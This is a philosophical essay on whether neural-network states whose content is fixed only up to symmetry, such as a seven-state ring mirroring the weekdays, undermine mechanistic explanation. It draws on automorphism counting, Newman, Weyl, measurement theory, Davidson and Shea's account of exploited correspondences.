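# Does content fixed only up to symmetry undermine mechanistic explanation of neural networks?

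## Symmetric domains, structural content and mechanistic explanation

In the philosophy of mind, structural theories of representation explain what the internal states of a brain or a machine stand for by the relations among those states. The usual model is a map, where dots stand for towns partly because the distances between the dots correspond to the distances between the towns. Philosophers now apply the idea to artificial neural networks as well, where symmetric structures pose a problem. Suppose a network has seven internal states that form a ring, and it moves one place round the ring each day. The ring matches the structure of the week as well as anything could, because each state leads to exactly one other, as each day does, and the network returns to its starting state after seven steps. But these relations don't determine which state stands for Monday, because the match is equally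 good whichever state we choose.

Call the ring's states s0 to s6. If s0 stands for Monday, s1 for Tuesday and so on, every step of the network matches the passing of a day. The steps match equally well if s0 stands for any other day and the rest follow in order. So if the states get their content only from mirroring the week, they represent the week, but nothing determines which state represents which day. Philosophers and interpretability researchers (who try to work out how trained networks produce their outputs) can disagree about whether this weakens explanations of how a network works.

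### Vehicles, domains and mappings

A vehicle is an internal state that represents something. In a network it is usually an activation pattern, the list of numbers that the units of a layer have at a given moment. The target domain is the set of things, with relations among them, that the vehicles represent according to the theory. For the ring network, the domain is the seven weekdays and whichever relations among them the theorist includes, and much will depend on that choice.

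Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, describes a structural correspondence as a way of assigning vehicles to external things so that a pattern of relations among the vehicles preserves a pattern of relations among the things. The two sets of relations can be of different kinds. For example, each place cell in a rat's brain fires most when the animal is in a certain location, and strong excitatory connections between two of these cells correspond to adjacency between the two locations.

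Artiga (2026), in *Understanding Structural Representations*, gives the formal condition, which comes from the philosopher Nicholas Shea. Let V be a relation among vehicles and H a relation among the items in the domain. A function f that maps the vehicles onto the items is a structural correspondence if, for every pair of vehicles x and y,

V(x, y) ↔ H(f(x), f(y)).

Two vehicles stand in relation V exactly when their items stand in relation H. In the ring, V might be "the network goes from x to y in one step" and H might be "y is the day after x".

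If f is also one-to-one, so that no two vehicles share an item, it is an isomorphism. An automorphism is an isomorphism from a structure to itself, or a relabelling of its items that leaves every stated relation unchanged. In logical terms, Barrett, Manchak and Weatherall (2023), in *On automorphism criteria for comparing amounts of mathematical structure*, define it as a one-to-one map from a set onto itself that preserves the extension of every predicate, meaning the items (or pairs, or triples) of which the predicate is true. For example, moving every day of the week on by three places is an automorphism for the predicate "the day after". It takes Monday and Tuesday to Thursday and Friday, and Friday is the day after Thursday just as Tuesday is the day after Monday.

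Isaac (2019) points out in *The Allegory of Isomorphism* that nobody can sensibly ask whether two structures are isomorphic before saying which relations the mapping has to preserve. For example, the natural numbers and the rational numbers match one-to-one as bare sets, but not as ordered sets, because there is always another rational between any two rationals, while there is no natural number between 2 and 3.

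### Counting the equally good assignments

The weekday puzzle is an instance of a general fact, and the proof takes two lines. Suppose that f preserves structure and that a is an automorphism of the domain. Then, for all vehicles x and y,

V(x, y) ↔ H(f(x), f(y)), because f preserves structure;

H(f(x), f(y)) ↔ H(a(f(x)), a(f(y))), because a is an automorphism.

Applying f and then a meets the same condition as applying f alone, so the structure gives no reason to prefer one over the other.

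It takes a little more work to show that there are exactly as many equally good assignments as automorphisms. Two different automorphisms disagree about at least one item, so following f with each of them gives two different assignments. In the other direction, let g be any rival isomorphism from the same vehicles to the same domain. Going backwards along f and then forwards along g takes the domain to itself and preserves H, so that round trip is an automorphism, and f followed by it is just g. Every rival therefore comes from some automorphism. (If f lumps several vehicles together on one item, as the wording in Artiga allows, the argument still gives at least that many assignments.)

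We call the resulting situation symmetry-level indeterminacy. The structure determines the domain, but it determines which vehicle stands for which item only up to an automorphism.

The extent of the indeterminacy depends on the relations. If the days are numbered from Monday = 0 to Sunday = 6, one such relation is distance round the circle, the number of steps between two days by the shorter way. Monday and Thursday are three apart, and Monday and Sunday are one apart. An automorphism preserves these distances, so it can send Monday to any of the seven days and Tuesday to either neighbour of that day. Those two choices determine where the other days go, so there are 7 × 2 = 14 automorphisms. Seven are shifts, which move every day forward by the same number of places (possibly zero), and seven are reflections, which reverse the order. The reflection that leaves Monday in place swaps Tuesday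 with Sunday, Wednesday with Saturday and Thursday with Friday.

If we replace distance with the relation "the day after", only the 7 shifts remain symmetries. The reflections fail because they reverse the order of the days. Tuesday is the day after Monday, but the reflection just described keeps Monday in place and moves Tuesday to Sunday, which is not the day after Monday.

Addition modulo 7 is ordinary addition in which the count starts again at 0 after 6, so 5 + 4 = 2. The numbers 0 to 6 form a group under this operation. Shifting every number by one does not preserve addition, because 1 + 2 = 3 becomes 2 + 3 = 4, which is false. Multiplying every number by the same nonzero factor does preserve it. Doubling, for instance, turns 1 + 2 = 3 into 2 + 4 = 6. An automorphism must keep 0 fixed, and where it sends 1 determines where it sends the rest, since every other number is a sum of ones.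 It can send 1 to any number except 0, so there are 6 automorphisms.

Finally, the week can be treated as a list with a first day and a last day. An automorphism must then send the first day to the first, the second to the second, and so on, so the only automorphism is the one that changes nothing. The months work the same way, except that in the case of addition a multiplier must share no factor with 12, because otherwise two months would land on the same spot. The only possible multipliers are therefore 1, 5, 7 and 11.

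| Relations included | Automorphisms, 7 weekdays | Automorphisms, 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| None (a bare set) | 5,040 | 479,001,600 |
| Distance round the circle | 14 | 24 |
| "The one after" | 7 | 12 |
| Addition (modulo 7 or 12) as a group | 6 | 4 |
| A list with a first and a last item | 1 | 1 |

The table only partly ranks the structures from least to most. By the usual criterion, which Barrett and colleagues discuss, one structure has at least as much structure as another on the same set if all its automorphisms are also automorphisms of the other. "The day after" therefore has more structure than distance, because its seven shifts are all among distance's fourteen automorphisms. Addition has only six automorphisms, but it does not have more structure than "the day after", because doubling preserves addition but not the order of the days. Nor does "the day after" have more structure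 than addition, since a shift of one day preserves the order but not addition. The only relabelling that preserves both relations is the one that leaves every day unchanged. Barrett and colleagues conclude that no comparison based on automorphisms alone can be fully satisfactory.

The addition row is also odd because people add a number of days to a day, not one day to another, such as Wednesday to Friday. To number the days so that they can be added to each other, someone has to pick one as zero, and the structure then singles that day out. With the numbering above, the structure does identify Monday, but only because Monday was chosen as zero. In *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026) study the circles that months form in word embeddings (the lists of numbers by which language models encode words). They make the same point about months,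 which match the elements of a cyclic group only after someone chooses a base point. Zero is special for a network that does arithmetic on numbers, but the day numbered zero isn't special for a network that handles weekdays unless something else makes it so.

The indeterminacy can also be uneven across a domain. If the months are numbered from January = 0 to December = 11 and the only structure is addition modulo 12, all four automorphisms leave January and July fixed. April can be swapped only with October, March only with November, and May only with September, but February, June, August and December are all interchangeable. A vehicle for July would therefore have a definite content, unlike a vehicle for February. On a plain circle, no item is fixed by every symmetry.

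An invariant is a property or relation that every automorphism of the domain preserves. If the structure of the week includes only the distances between days, "three days apart" is an invariant. "Two days later" becomes one only when the structure also includes "the day after". "Is Monday" is not an invariant in either case, unless the structure includes a zero or a first day. An anchor, which is an item whose vehicle is fixed by something other than the structure, would reduce the number of possible assignments of items to vehicles.

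*Unambiguous Representations in Neural Networks* (2025) tests the opening question on a network that classifies handwritten digits. The experimenters scrambled the neurons and asked whether relations among them are enough to recover which digit each output neuron represents and which image position each input neuron represents. The image positions have symmetries. If adjacency on a square grid of pixels were the only relation available, four rotations (counting the rotation by zero degrees) and four reflections would preserve it, so even a perfect method could not choose among eight layouts. The connections in a trained network may well carry more information than adjacency, but whether they carry enough to identify a single layout has to be tested by experiment.

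### A wider problem, from 1928

The weekday puzzle is easy to mistake for an older and much larger worry about structure. Bertrand Russell argued in *The Analysis of Matter* (1927) that people can know the structure of the unperceived world and nothing more about it. Max Newman replied in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"* (1928) that this would leave them knowing almost nothing, because "Any collection of things can be organised so as to have the structure W," provided that there are the right number of them. For example, we can give seven coins the structure of the week by putting them in any order and defining "next" to suit. So if we know only that some relation gives the world a certain structure, we know nothing about the world except how many things it contains.

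Newman considered the reply that only real relations should count, not fictitious ones defined only by listing pairs. He answered with an example of four events, one named with a Latin letter and the other three with Greek letters. The relation "denoted by letters of different alphabets" has some content, however trivial, yet it produces exactly the arbitrary structure that the reply was supposed to exclude. He concluded that to know more than how many things there are, we have to know directly which relation generates the structure.

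Current versions of the worry are about representation. Williams imagines that distances among activation patterns in a frog's brain happen to match distances among asteroids in a distant galaxy. The match is real but has nothing to do with the frog, so hardly anyone holds that structural correspondence is sufficient for representation. Most theorists add that the system must use, or exploit, the correspondence. *Exploited isomorphism and structural representation* is about this condition.

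Isaac thinks the objection confuses a mathematical model with a claim about what represents what. A claim of isomorphism has meaning only relative to structure specified beforehand. There should also be some reason to expect the match, such as a process that produces it, as light and the lens of the eye produce an image on the retina. Someone could invent an ordering of the rationals that matches the natural numbers, but nobody would be convinced that the two are alike in order.

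This seems a good answer to the coins and the asteroids, but it doesn't help with the weekdays, because an automorphism introduces no new relation or foreign domain. It preserves the relation that everyone agreed on in advance. Newman's paper also contains this smaller problem, in a footnote describing a society of four people in which A knows B, B knows C, C knows D, D knows A, and nobody else is acquainted. Four dots on a circle map this society. If the letters are erased, there are eight ways to put them back that preserve who knows whom. Here the domain and its relations are taken as given, and the only question is what they leave open.

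The puzzle is also separate from the free choice of axes in activation space, which has one dimension per unit and in which each activation pattern is a point. That choice concerns the vehicles of representation, not their targets. Storan and colleagues derive their embeddings only up to an orthogonal transform (a rotation or mirror flip of the whole space), but each month keeps its own point whichever axes are chosen.

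### What an explanation of a network has to explain

A mechanistic explanation accounts for what a system does in terms of its parts, their activities and their organisation. Suppose the seven-state network also takes questions, such as which day comes three days after Monday. The parts would be the seven activation patterns and the components that read in a word, advance the pattern and turn it into an output word. An explanation would describe what each component does to the pattern, in what order, and what each passes to the next. It would also have to support predictions about interventions, which are experiments that change an internal state and observe the effect on later states or the output. If an experimenter replaces s2 with s4 just before the output component, the network should name the day two days after the one it would otherwise have named.

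That prediction shows why the choice of relations matters. If the structure includes "the day after", the prediction is the same under all seven assignments. If it includes only distance, the answer moves two days forward under seven of the fourteen assignments and two days back under the other seven, so an experimenter who knew only the distances could not predict the direction.

Explaining a network can mean explaining any of three things, and arguments about content tend to switch between them. The simplest is its behaviour, meaning which outputs follow which inputs. An observer can record all of this without looking inside the network.

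Two networks with identical behaviour may still respond quite differently to interventions on their internal workings. Williams borrows an example from Shea to show why the effects of interventions matter. Suppose that neurons differ slightly in colour, and that their hues happen to mirror some relation in the animal's surroundings. No process in the brain takes a difference in hue as its input, so the mirroring has no effect on the brain's processing. The vector arithmetic that Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick found in language models, which Williams also discusses, looks more promising. When a model answers a question about the capital of Poland, certain layers add a particular vector to the current activation pattern, which changes the answer from "Poland" to "Warsaw". When the experimenters added that vector in other prompts, a pattern that would have led to "China" led to "Beijing", and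 one that would have led to "Somalia" led to "Mogadishu". The intervention had no effect in 37% of cases.

Countries and their capitals also form a symmetric domain, with far more symmetries than the days of the week. If "is the capital of" is the only relation, swapping France with Poland and Paris with Warsaw changes nothing, and neither does any other reshuffling of the pairs. The finding that one vector takes countries to their capitals holds under all of these swaps, but whether a particular pattern leads to the word "Beijing" depends on how the network connects patterns to words.

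Success at a task in the world depends on facts outside the network, and also on what one takes the task to be. Williams supposes that Poland moves its capital to Kraków, that nobody retrains the model, and that most people have not yet heard the news. The model behaves as before, still answering "Warsaw", and interventions on it presumably have the same effects as before. It now fails if its task is to name capitals, but it still succeeds if its task is to predict the word that people are most likely to write next.

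Artiga describes a test, proposed by earlier writers, for whether a correspondence helps to explain success. The test is to make the correspondence tighter or looser and see whether performance rises or falls with it. The ring network could well pass. If damage made it occasionally skip a state, it would lose track of the week and give wrong answers. But the test as it stands cannot single out one assignment of states to days, because an assignment and its shifted versions preserve the stated relations to exactly the same degree, so whatever loosens one loosens them all. Yet success also depends on which state goes with which day, just as a calendar that runs three days slow is always wrong even though its weekdays are in the right order.

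There are roughly four competing views on what follows for mechanistic explanation. The first is that the explanation lacks nothing it needs, because the invariants provide the whole explanation and the names of the days are a convenience. The second is that one of the states really does stand for Monday, and a purely structural theory leaves that content out. The third is that structure does leave it out, but the interface supplies it through the inputs, outputs, sensors or actions that connect the internal states to things outside the system. The fourth is that there is no fact about which state stands for Monday beyond what the symmetry leaves settled, so the question has no further answer.

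## The view that content up to symmetry is enough

Some would say that an explanation loses nothing by leaving out which state stands for Monday. The mathematician Hermann Weyl gave the most general reason for this view in a 1952 formula, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Symmetry and Symmetry Breaking* quotes: "objectivity means invariance with respect to the group of automorphisms". By this test, only what every automorphism leaves unchanged is objective, so "two days later" can be objective but "is Monday" is not.

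Scholz (2015), in *Weyl's search for a difference between 'physical' and 'mathematical' automorphisms*, describes a lecture from the late 1940s in which Weyl proposed to start from the group and count as objective whatever it leaves unchanged. Democritus, by contrast, had thought that "vertical" was an objective direction, and Newton had believed in absolute space. On Weyl's approach, what counts as objective depends on the group. He thought that mathematicians could choose it quite freely, but that physicists have to find out which group nature has. For example, enlarging everything in space by the same factor preserves all angles and ratios of lengths, so Euclidean geometry has no absolute unit of length. But the laws that govern atoms do fix a length, so the enlargement is not a symmetry of physics.

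A researcher may likewise find it convenient to treat a network's representation of the weekdays as a plain circle, with reflections among its symmetries. But if the network only moves forward through the week, this symmetry group is too large, because reflections discard the direction, which is objective. So "content up to symmetry" has to mean content up to the symmetries that preserve every relation the explanation relies on.

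The philosophers Talal Debs and Michael Redhead use the name "invariantism" for the view that invariance is necessary and sufficient for objectivity. One can accept a symmetry without accepting invariantism. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, a symmetry may mean that our description contains something redundant or that the world contains something we can't observe. Someone who believes that s0 stands for Monday can agree about all the symmetries of the week and say that this fact can't be determined from the structure. Weyl's criterion makes the view precise, but we need some other reason to believe it.

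### Temperatures and weekdays

The theory of measurement offers a more practical reason. In 1946 the psychologist S. S. Stevens classified scales by the changes that leave them equally good. For instance, multiplying a Celsius temperature by 1.8 and adding 32 converts it to Fahrenheit, which is an equally good scale. The philosopher Patrick Suppes and the mathematical psychologist R. Duncan Luce were among those who turned this into a theory of meaningfulness. On this theory, a numerical statement is meaningful only if its truth doesn't depend on which permissible scale we use.

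Suppose that it is 10 °C in the morning, 20 °C at noon and 30 °C in the afternoon. In Fahrenheit, these temperatures are 50, 68 and 86. The noon temperature is twice the morning temperature in Celsius but only 1.36 times it in Fahrenheit, so the ratio of two temperatures depends on the scale. The rise from morning to afternoon, however, is twice the rise from morning to noon in both Celsius (20 degrees against 10) and Fahrenheit (36 against 18). Ratios of differences are always the same on both scales, because the added 32 cancels when we subtract one temperature from another, and the factor of 1.8 cancels when we divide one difference by another.

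"Twice as hot" becomes meaningful if we add absolute zero to the structure, because the allowed scales can then differ only in the size of their unit. Something twice as hot as 10 °C is at about 293 °C.

Numbering the weekdays works in much the same way. With Monday as 0, Friday's number (4) is twice Wednesday's (2). If we start from Sunday instead, the numbers are 5 and 3, and the claim is false. But Friday's number is two more than Wednesday's either way. Luce pointed out in 1978 that this test is equivalent to Weyl's, because the numerical statements that remain true under every permissible change of scale correspond to the relations preserved by every automorphism of the things measured.

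### Davidson's use of the analogy

The philosopher Donald Davidson applied this reasoning to minds. He had worked on the theory with Suppes and J. C. C. McKinsey after moving to Stanford in 1951, as Lepore and Ludwig recount. *What is present to the mind* compares the sentences we use to describe people's beliefs with the numbers we use to describe temperatures. Water freezes at 32 °F, which is also 0 °C, and its temperature is no less real for having two descriptions. In the same way, two different sets of sentences might describe someone's thoughts equally well without making the thoughts any less definite. Davidson was answering John Searle, who found it incomprehensible that two quite different interpretations of one thought could both be correct, and Jerry Fodor, who saw such indeterminacy as a threat to the reality of beliefs.

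Pietroski (1994), in *A Defense of Derangement*, quotes another of Davidson's examples. If the numbers 1, 2 and 3 capture how much someone values three options, then so do −17, −2 and 13, which we get by multiplying each number by 15 and subtracting 32. Pietroski adds that having two correct temperature scales doesn't mean there is no fact about what the temperature is.

For a network, the days would take the place of the numbers. "s0 stands for Monday" and "s0 stands for Tuesday" would then be two ways of describing one state, each correct within its own scheme. 0 °C and 32 °F are the same temperature even though 0 and 32 are different numbers, so the fact that Monday and Tuesday are different days is not by itself an objection. According to Davies (1999), in *Davidson, indeterminacy, and measurement*, measurement theorists about the mind hold that a belief needn't have any causal connection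 with a proposition, just as an object that weighs 10 grams needn't have any with the number 10.

The analogy with temperature shows that a content can be real even if we can label it in several ways, but not that the days of the week are only labels, which a critic will deny. Nobody thinks that a warm room represents a number, but a state that represents Monday is supposed to have something to do with Monday.

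Davidson also thought that nothing settles what our words refer to. Robert Williams (2012), in *Davidson on reference* (not the Williams who writes about language models), illustrates the argument with the sentence "Asa runs". Suppose that Beth is Asa's best friend. We could take "Asa" to refer to Beth if we also took "runs" to be true of anyone who is the best friend of someone who runs. If best friends are paired one to one, the sentence is still true exactly when Asa runs. Both changes are needed. If "Asa" referred to Beth and "runs" kept its usual meaning, the sentence would be about whether Beth runs. Shifting the week is simpler, because "the day after" still holds between the same pairs of days and needs no adjustment.

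### The relabelling argument

We can state the argument directly for the seven-state network that answers questions such as which day comes three days after Monday. Suppose the input word "Monday" leads to state s0, "Tuesday" to s1 and so on, and each state leads to the same word at the output. A labelling L assigns a day to every input word, internal state and output word.

1. To predict an answer, we use L to go from the input word w to a day, apply a relation among days, and use L again to go back to a word. If h(d) is the day three days after d, we predict the word v for which L(v) = h(L(w)).
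2. Let a be an automorphism of the week, such as the shift by one day, and apply it to all the labels at once. The word "Monday" and the state s0 now both stand for Tuesday.
3. The new labels predict the word v for which a(L(v)) = h(a(L(w))). Because a preserves "three days later", the right-hand side equals a(h(L(w))). Because a is one-to-one, it follows that L(v) = h(L(w)), which is the old prediction.
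4. Interventions work the same way. If an experimenter inserts a different state, we go from that state to a day, apply whatever relation describes the remaining steps, and go back to a word.
5. The two labellings therefore agree about every answer and every intervention, so the choice between them does no predictive work.

For example, the usual labels predict that the answer to "three days after Monday" is "Thursday". Under the shifted labels, the word "Monday" stands for Tuesday, three days later is Friday, and the word for Friday is "Thursday", so the prediction is the same. If an experimenter replaces s3 with s5 just before the output, the usual labels predict "Saturday". The shifted labels also predict "Saturday", because under them s5 stands for Sunday and the word for Sunday is "Saturday".

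We have to relabel everything, because an acceptable labelling must preserve the way states connect to words. If we shift only the states, s3 stands for Friday and we wrongly predict that the network will print "Friday". Someone who thinks that the word "Monday" has a fixed meaning won't agree to shift it, and the view that inputs and outputs supply the content starts from this objection.

The relabelling also has to preserve the relations we use. If we reflect all the labels, we wrongly predict "Friday" instead of "Thursday".

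The argument may prove too much. If we swap only Monday and Thursday in all the labels, we can still keep every prediction by replacing "the day after" with a relation scrambled to match, much as Davidson's argument changes what "runs" is true of. (A similar dispute arises over logic gates, where exchanging true and false turns an AND gate into an OR gate.) If only predictions mattered, the order of the days would be as dispensable as their names, and we would again face Newman's complaint that we learn almost nothing from structure alone.

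A defender can answer that "the day after" gives a simpler explanation than the scrambled relation. Simplicity depends partly on vocabulary, since, as Robert Williams points out, we could always invent a single word for the complicated predicate. But the network performs the same operation at every step, which is some reason to prefer the ordinary relation. Simplicity is no reason to prefer one shift over another, because they all use the same relation. So the argument supports treating the names differently from the order, as long as we have independent grounds for the order.

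### What content remains

Taken on its own, s0 has no content that distinguishes it from s1, since each just stands for a day. Pairs of states have much more content. If the structure includes "the day after", then s2 stands for a day two days later than s0 does under all seven assignments. Every relation from "zero days later" to "six days later" likewise holds between the same states under every assignment, and so does any combination of them, such as "one or two days later". That makes 2⁷ = 128 two-place relations, counting the one that never holds.

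The network's operations also have definite contents. Suppose a component maps each day d to a day g(d), and this description is the same under every shift. Then g(d + 1) = g(d) + 1, so the component adds a fixed number of days. We can say that it adds three days, for instance, without saying which state stands for which day.

Much less is preserved if the structure includes only distances. All fourteen symmetries then preserve only 16 two-place relations and one operation, which leaves each day as it is. With twelve months, "add six months" is also preserved, since going six months forward or back leads to the same month.

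The other way to state what remains is to keep the names and consider all seven assignments together. A claim about content then counts as true if it holds under every assignment. Robert Williams discusses a similar device for reference. An odd consequence here is that "Exactly one state stands for Monday" comes out true, although we can't truly say of any state that it stands for Monday. Defenders can accept this because the sentence describes the whole arrangement and doesn't pick out a state. George (2004) describes a similar approach to thought, which begins by asking what translation between languages preserves.

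### Do we need to say what the descriptions share?

A natural objection is that a list of seven equivalent assignments doesn't tell us what they have in common. Philosophers of physics have had the same argument about physical theories. In Newton's theory of gravity, we can add the same constant velocity to everything in the universe without changing any distance between bodies or breaking any law. According to *Invariance, Intrinsicality and Perspicuity* (Jacobs, 2022), the standard view is that models that differ only in this way represent the same state of affairs. Philosophers disagree about when we are entitled to say so.

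Jacobs reports that Thomas Møller-Nielsen distinguished two approaches to symmetry-related models in 2017. The interpretational approach allows us to treat the models as equivalent straight away. The motivational approach, which Møller-Nielsen favours, requires us to have a clear account of the reality they share first. Electromagnetism is one of his examples. Physicists can describe it with the vector potential, which can change while the electric and magnetic fields stay the same, or with the Faraday tensor, which combines the two fields and so stays the same too. Møller-Nielsen thinks the tensor gives us a clear account of the shared reality. The philosopher John Earman had already called something like the interpretational approach a "cheap instrumentalist rip-off".

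Dewar (2016), in *Sophistication about symmetries*, argues that we don't have to rewrite a theory in terms of invariants, which he calls reducing it. We can instead use a "sophisticated" theory, in which the symmetries act as isomorphisms between models. Jacobs explains that we can do this internally, by choosing mathematical objects that make the models isomorphic, or externally, by stipulating which transformations count as isomorphisms. Martens and Read (2020), in *Sophistry about symmetries?*, find the programme underdeveloped. Jacobs thinks the external version tells us what the world is like only indirectly, through a class of arbitrary coordinate systems, and he regards this as a serious defect.

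The week can be described in all of these ways. A reduced description lists relations such as "two days later". An internal one describes a cycle of seven items without names, and an external one gives the seven labellings with the stipulation that they are equivalent. Bradley and Weatherall (2026), in *We Have Never Been Sophisticated*, argue that there is no important difference between reduction and internal sophistication, and in this simple case they seem to be right.

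The objection isn't a serious problem for the ring network. We can say that its seven states form a cycle and that each step represents the passing of one day. That is a direct description, and anyone can work out the seven assignments from it. We can describe any finite domain this way if we know its relations, by keeping the relations and dropping the names. When a researcher finds that several labellings predict equally well but doesn't know which relations they share, the explanation is unfinished and the objection has more force.

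The comparison with physics has a weakness, however. Sophistication treats points of space as having no identity beyond their qualities and relations. That's plausible for points, but Monday differs from Sunday in many ways unrelated to the order of the week. For example, most offices are open on Monday. The shifts are symmetries of the relations we included, but not of every fact about the days.

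### Prediction and success

This leads to the objection that labels can help explain why a network succeeds even if they don't help predict what it does. Passengers in a closed cabin on Galileo's ship can't find out by experiment whether the ship is at rest or moving steadily, but people on the shore can see whether it moves relative to them. Similarly, no experiment on the network alone favours one labelling, but whether the network gives the right day depends on how its states correspond to the calendar.

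A defender can reply that this alignment belongs in the explanation too. The network is in s0 on Mondays, s0 leads to the word "Monday", and the network moves to the next state each day. Together these facts explain why it gives the right answer, without any claim about what s0 represents.

Explanations also often mention things that vary under a symmetry, as Jacobs (2021) points out about physics in *Symmetries as a Guide to the Structure of Physical Quantities*. According to *The Representational Role of Sophisticated Theories* (2022), Dewar even holds that a sophisticated theory can explain better than a reduced one while attributing the same structure to the world. So a defender can use the names of the days to make an explanation easier to follow. Hartry Field held a similar view of reference. Robert Williams reports that Field thought a permuted reference relation would explain everything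 equally well, and that he compared our preference for the usual one to the convention of driving on the right.

Williams is less sure that reference does so little. Someone who points to a chair and says only "Ada" can tell people where Ada will sit, so a name seems able to convey this without a sentence. (Some linguists would say that the speaker has left out the rest of a sentence.) He also makes a comparison that helps the defender. Physicists introduced atoms to explain heat and then found that atoms also explained Brownian motion. Philosophers introduced reference to explain truth conditions, and it is not obvious that it explains anything else. We can likewise ask what the claim that s0 stands for Monday explains that the relations among the states and their alignment with words and the calendar don't. A critic may answer that standing for Monday is nothing more than lining up with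 Mondays in a system that relies on this to get the day right.

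## The view that the symmetry exposes missing content

If a state stands for Monday because it lines up with Mondays in a system that relies on this, then a theory based only on the relations among states leaves something out. Suppose a bakery uses the seven-state network to schedule deliveries to a shop that closes on Sundays. The network falls a day behind, so on Sunday it is in s5, its state for Saturdays, and the driver finds the shop locked. The relations among the network's states are unchanged. To explain the wasted trip, we have to mention that the network was in its Saturday state on a Sunday, and a purely structural theory cannot identify any state as the Saturday state.

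Someone who is satisfied with invariants could instead say that the network sends a van whenever it is in s5, and that this time it was in s5 on a Sunday. That is correct, but it doesn't explain why being in s5 on a Sunday was a mistake. Explaining the mistake requires a fact about which day s5 should correspond to, and the relations among the seven states don't provide one.

### Correspondences that a system exploits

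*Representation in Cognitive Science* (Shea 2018) gives a detailed account of where such facts come from, and makes precise the requirement from *Exploited isomorphism and structural representation* that a system must exploit the correspondence. A correspondence is exploitable if it meets two conditions. First, the system's processing must be systematically sensitive to the relation among the vehicles, so that it treats two pairs of vehicles alike when they stand in the same relation. Second, the items the vehicles correspond to, and the relation among those items, must matter to the system's task functions. A task function is an outcome that the system reliably brings about from various starting points, and that natural selection, learning, design or the system's own survival has reinforced. The correspondence grounds content if it directly explains how the system achieves such outcomes.

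The first condition rules out cases like the alarm calls of vervet monkeys, which have different calls for eagles, leopards and snakes. Eagles are usually higher off the ground than leopards, and leopards are higher than snakes, so we can define a relation among the three calls that matches "higher than". But a monkey that hears a call responds to that call alone and doesn't compare it with the others, so its response doesn't depend on this correspondence.

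Rats use relations among their place cells to represent distances between places. Before setting off, a rat's brain can run through sequences of these cells, and the sequence that finishes soonest corresponds to the shortest route. But Shea thinks that each cell represents a particular place because its firing correlates with the rat's location and the rat's behaviour relies on that correlation, not because of the cell's relations to other cells. In a square arena with food in one corner, distances alone would allow eight ways of matching cells to places, and under six of them the cell for the food corner would represent a different corner.

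Artiga distinguishes two senses of "using a structure". A system might use only the fact that each vehicle corresponds to a certain item, or it might also use the relations between vehicles. Someone who travels from Paris to Berlin with a map uses both. The trip's success depends on matching both the dots to the right cities and the distances on the map to the real ones, so an explanation that mentioned only the distances would be incomplete.

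Whether a system needs both depends on its task. Shea discusses a toy car invented by the philosopher Robert Cummins, in which a pin moves along a slot in a card as the wheels turn. The slot has the same bends as the track and steers the car round it. The car can't detect where it is, so someone has to start the pin at the point on the card that corresponds to the car's position. Suppose instead that the track is a closed loop with seven identical bends. If the pin starts at the wrong bend, the car still stays on the track, because every bend is alike. But if the car has to stop for fuel at the third bend, it will stop in the wrong place. The symmetry does no harm when the conditions for success have the same symmetry as the domain. They don't when the task is to keep a delivery van away from a shop on Sundays, because success then depends on which day it is.

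Shea also has a principle that counts against giving all seven states the same content, "a day". When a stage of processing can be in several mutually exclusive states, and each affects later processing differently, an explanation is usually better if it gives them different contents. For example, a frog has an array of cells that trigger its tongue, each aimed at a different place. Interpreting every cell as representing a fly somewhere nearby wouldn't explain why the tongue goes to the right spot. Similarly, "a day" doesn't explain why s3 leads to the word "Thursday" and s4 to "Friday". The principle is not strict, though, and a defender of invariants will reply that the states' connections to the words explain this difference by themselves.

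### Two tests for language models

Williams uses Shea's account to ask what language models represent. He divides exploitation into two tests. Internal relations pass the test of causal sensitivity if later processing responds to them. The colours of neurons fail this test. Internal relations pass the test of success relevance if the system does better at its task when they match the outside structure more closely. The frog and the asteroids fail this second test.

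A network's design affects whether it passes the first test. Mallory argues in *Formats of representation in large language models* that structural representation requires an operation that uses the relations between vehicles. Attention heads, the components of a language model that compare activation patterns from different positions in a text, perform such an operation. Mallory contrasts them with older recurrent networks, which compress the preceding text into a single pattern and have no operation for comparing one word's pattern with another's.

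The second test depends on what counts as success, which Williams looks for in a model's training. In pre-training, the learning algorithm adjusts the model according to how well it predicted the next token (a word or part of a word), so success is producing a probable continuation. Some models are then trained on human feedback. People compare the model's answers, a second network learns their preferences, and its scores serve as a reward. If people prefer honest and helpful answers, this training reinforces true answers because they are true.

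So in the story about Kraków, "Warsaw" is still a success for a model with only pre-training, but not for one trained on feedback from people who have heard the news. Both standards depend on which city the model names, so both go beyond what a purely structural theory can provide. But they may fix different content, since success at prediction could tie a state to the word "Monday" without tying it to the day. The models that Williams considers handle only text, which makes it harder to see how they could represent days at all. He doesn't rule out that a model with only pre-training represents the world, since it might infer the facts in order to predict what people will write.

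To find out, he proposes adjusting the geometry of a model's activation space to fit either the real-world structure or the statistics of words more closely, and seeing which change improves performance more. The two can differ because some countries, such as Australia, probably appear in text more often with another city than with their capital. Williams finds a partial precedent in a 2023 experiment by Chen and colleagues. They trained a probe, a small model that reads information out of activations, to recover the latitude and longitude of cities. When they pushed a city's activation pattern away from the position the probe implied was correct, the language models became markedly worse at naming the city's country. Williams points out that the models had only been pre-trained, although the experimenters marked their answers against the facts. He adds that nobody compared the effect with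 the effect of disturbing a rival correspondence.

Even the full version of this test would distinguish only between two domains. Like the test Artiga describes, it can't distinguish among the seven shifts within one domain. To test the assignment, an experimenter would have to shift every day state forward by one day at some stage and leave all later stages unchanged. The relations among the states would still match those among the days of the week perfectly, but every answer would be one day late.

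### The argument from error

The critic can also argue from the nature of representation. The sea level carries information about the moon's position, but nobody thinks it represents the moon. Facchin (2021), in *Structural representations do not meet the job description challenge*, explains that something counts as a representation only if it can misrepresent, and the sea level can't misrepresent where the moon is. On any given day, one of the seven assignments makes s0 stand for that day. If nothing favours the other six, s0 is never definitely wrong, so the critic concludes that it doesn't represent a day.

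This is slightly too strong, because some errors survive every relabelling. Suppose the network passes through s0, s1 and s3 on three successive days. If s0 and s1 were right, then s3 was wrong, and if s3 was right, then s0 and s1 were wrong. Each of the seven assignments makes at least one state wrong, so the network made an error, although there is no fact about which day it did so. A purely structural theory can therefore allow for some misrepresentation. It can't allow for the error that misled the driver, in which every state is wrong by the same amount, because some assignment makes a network with that error right every day.

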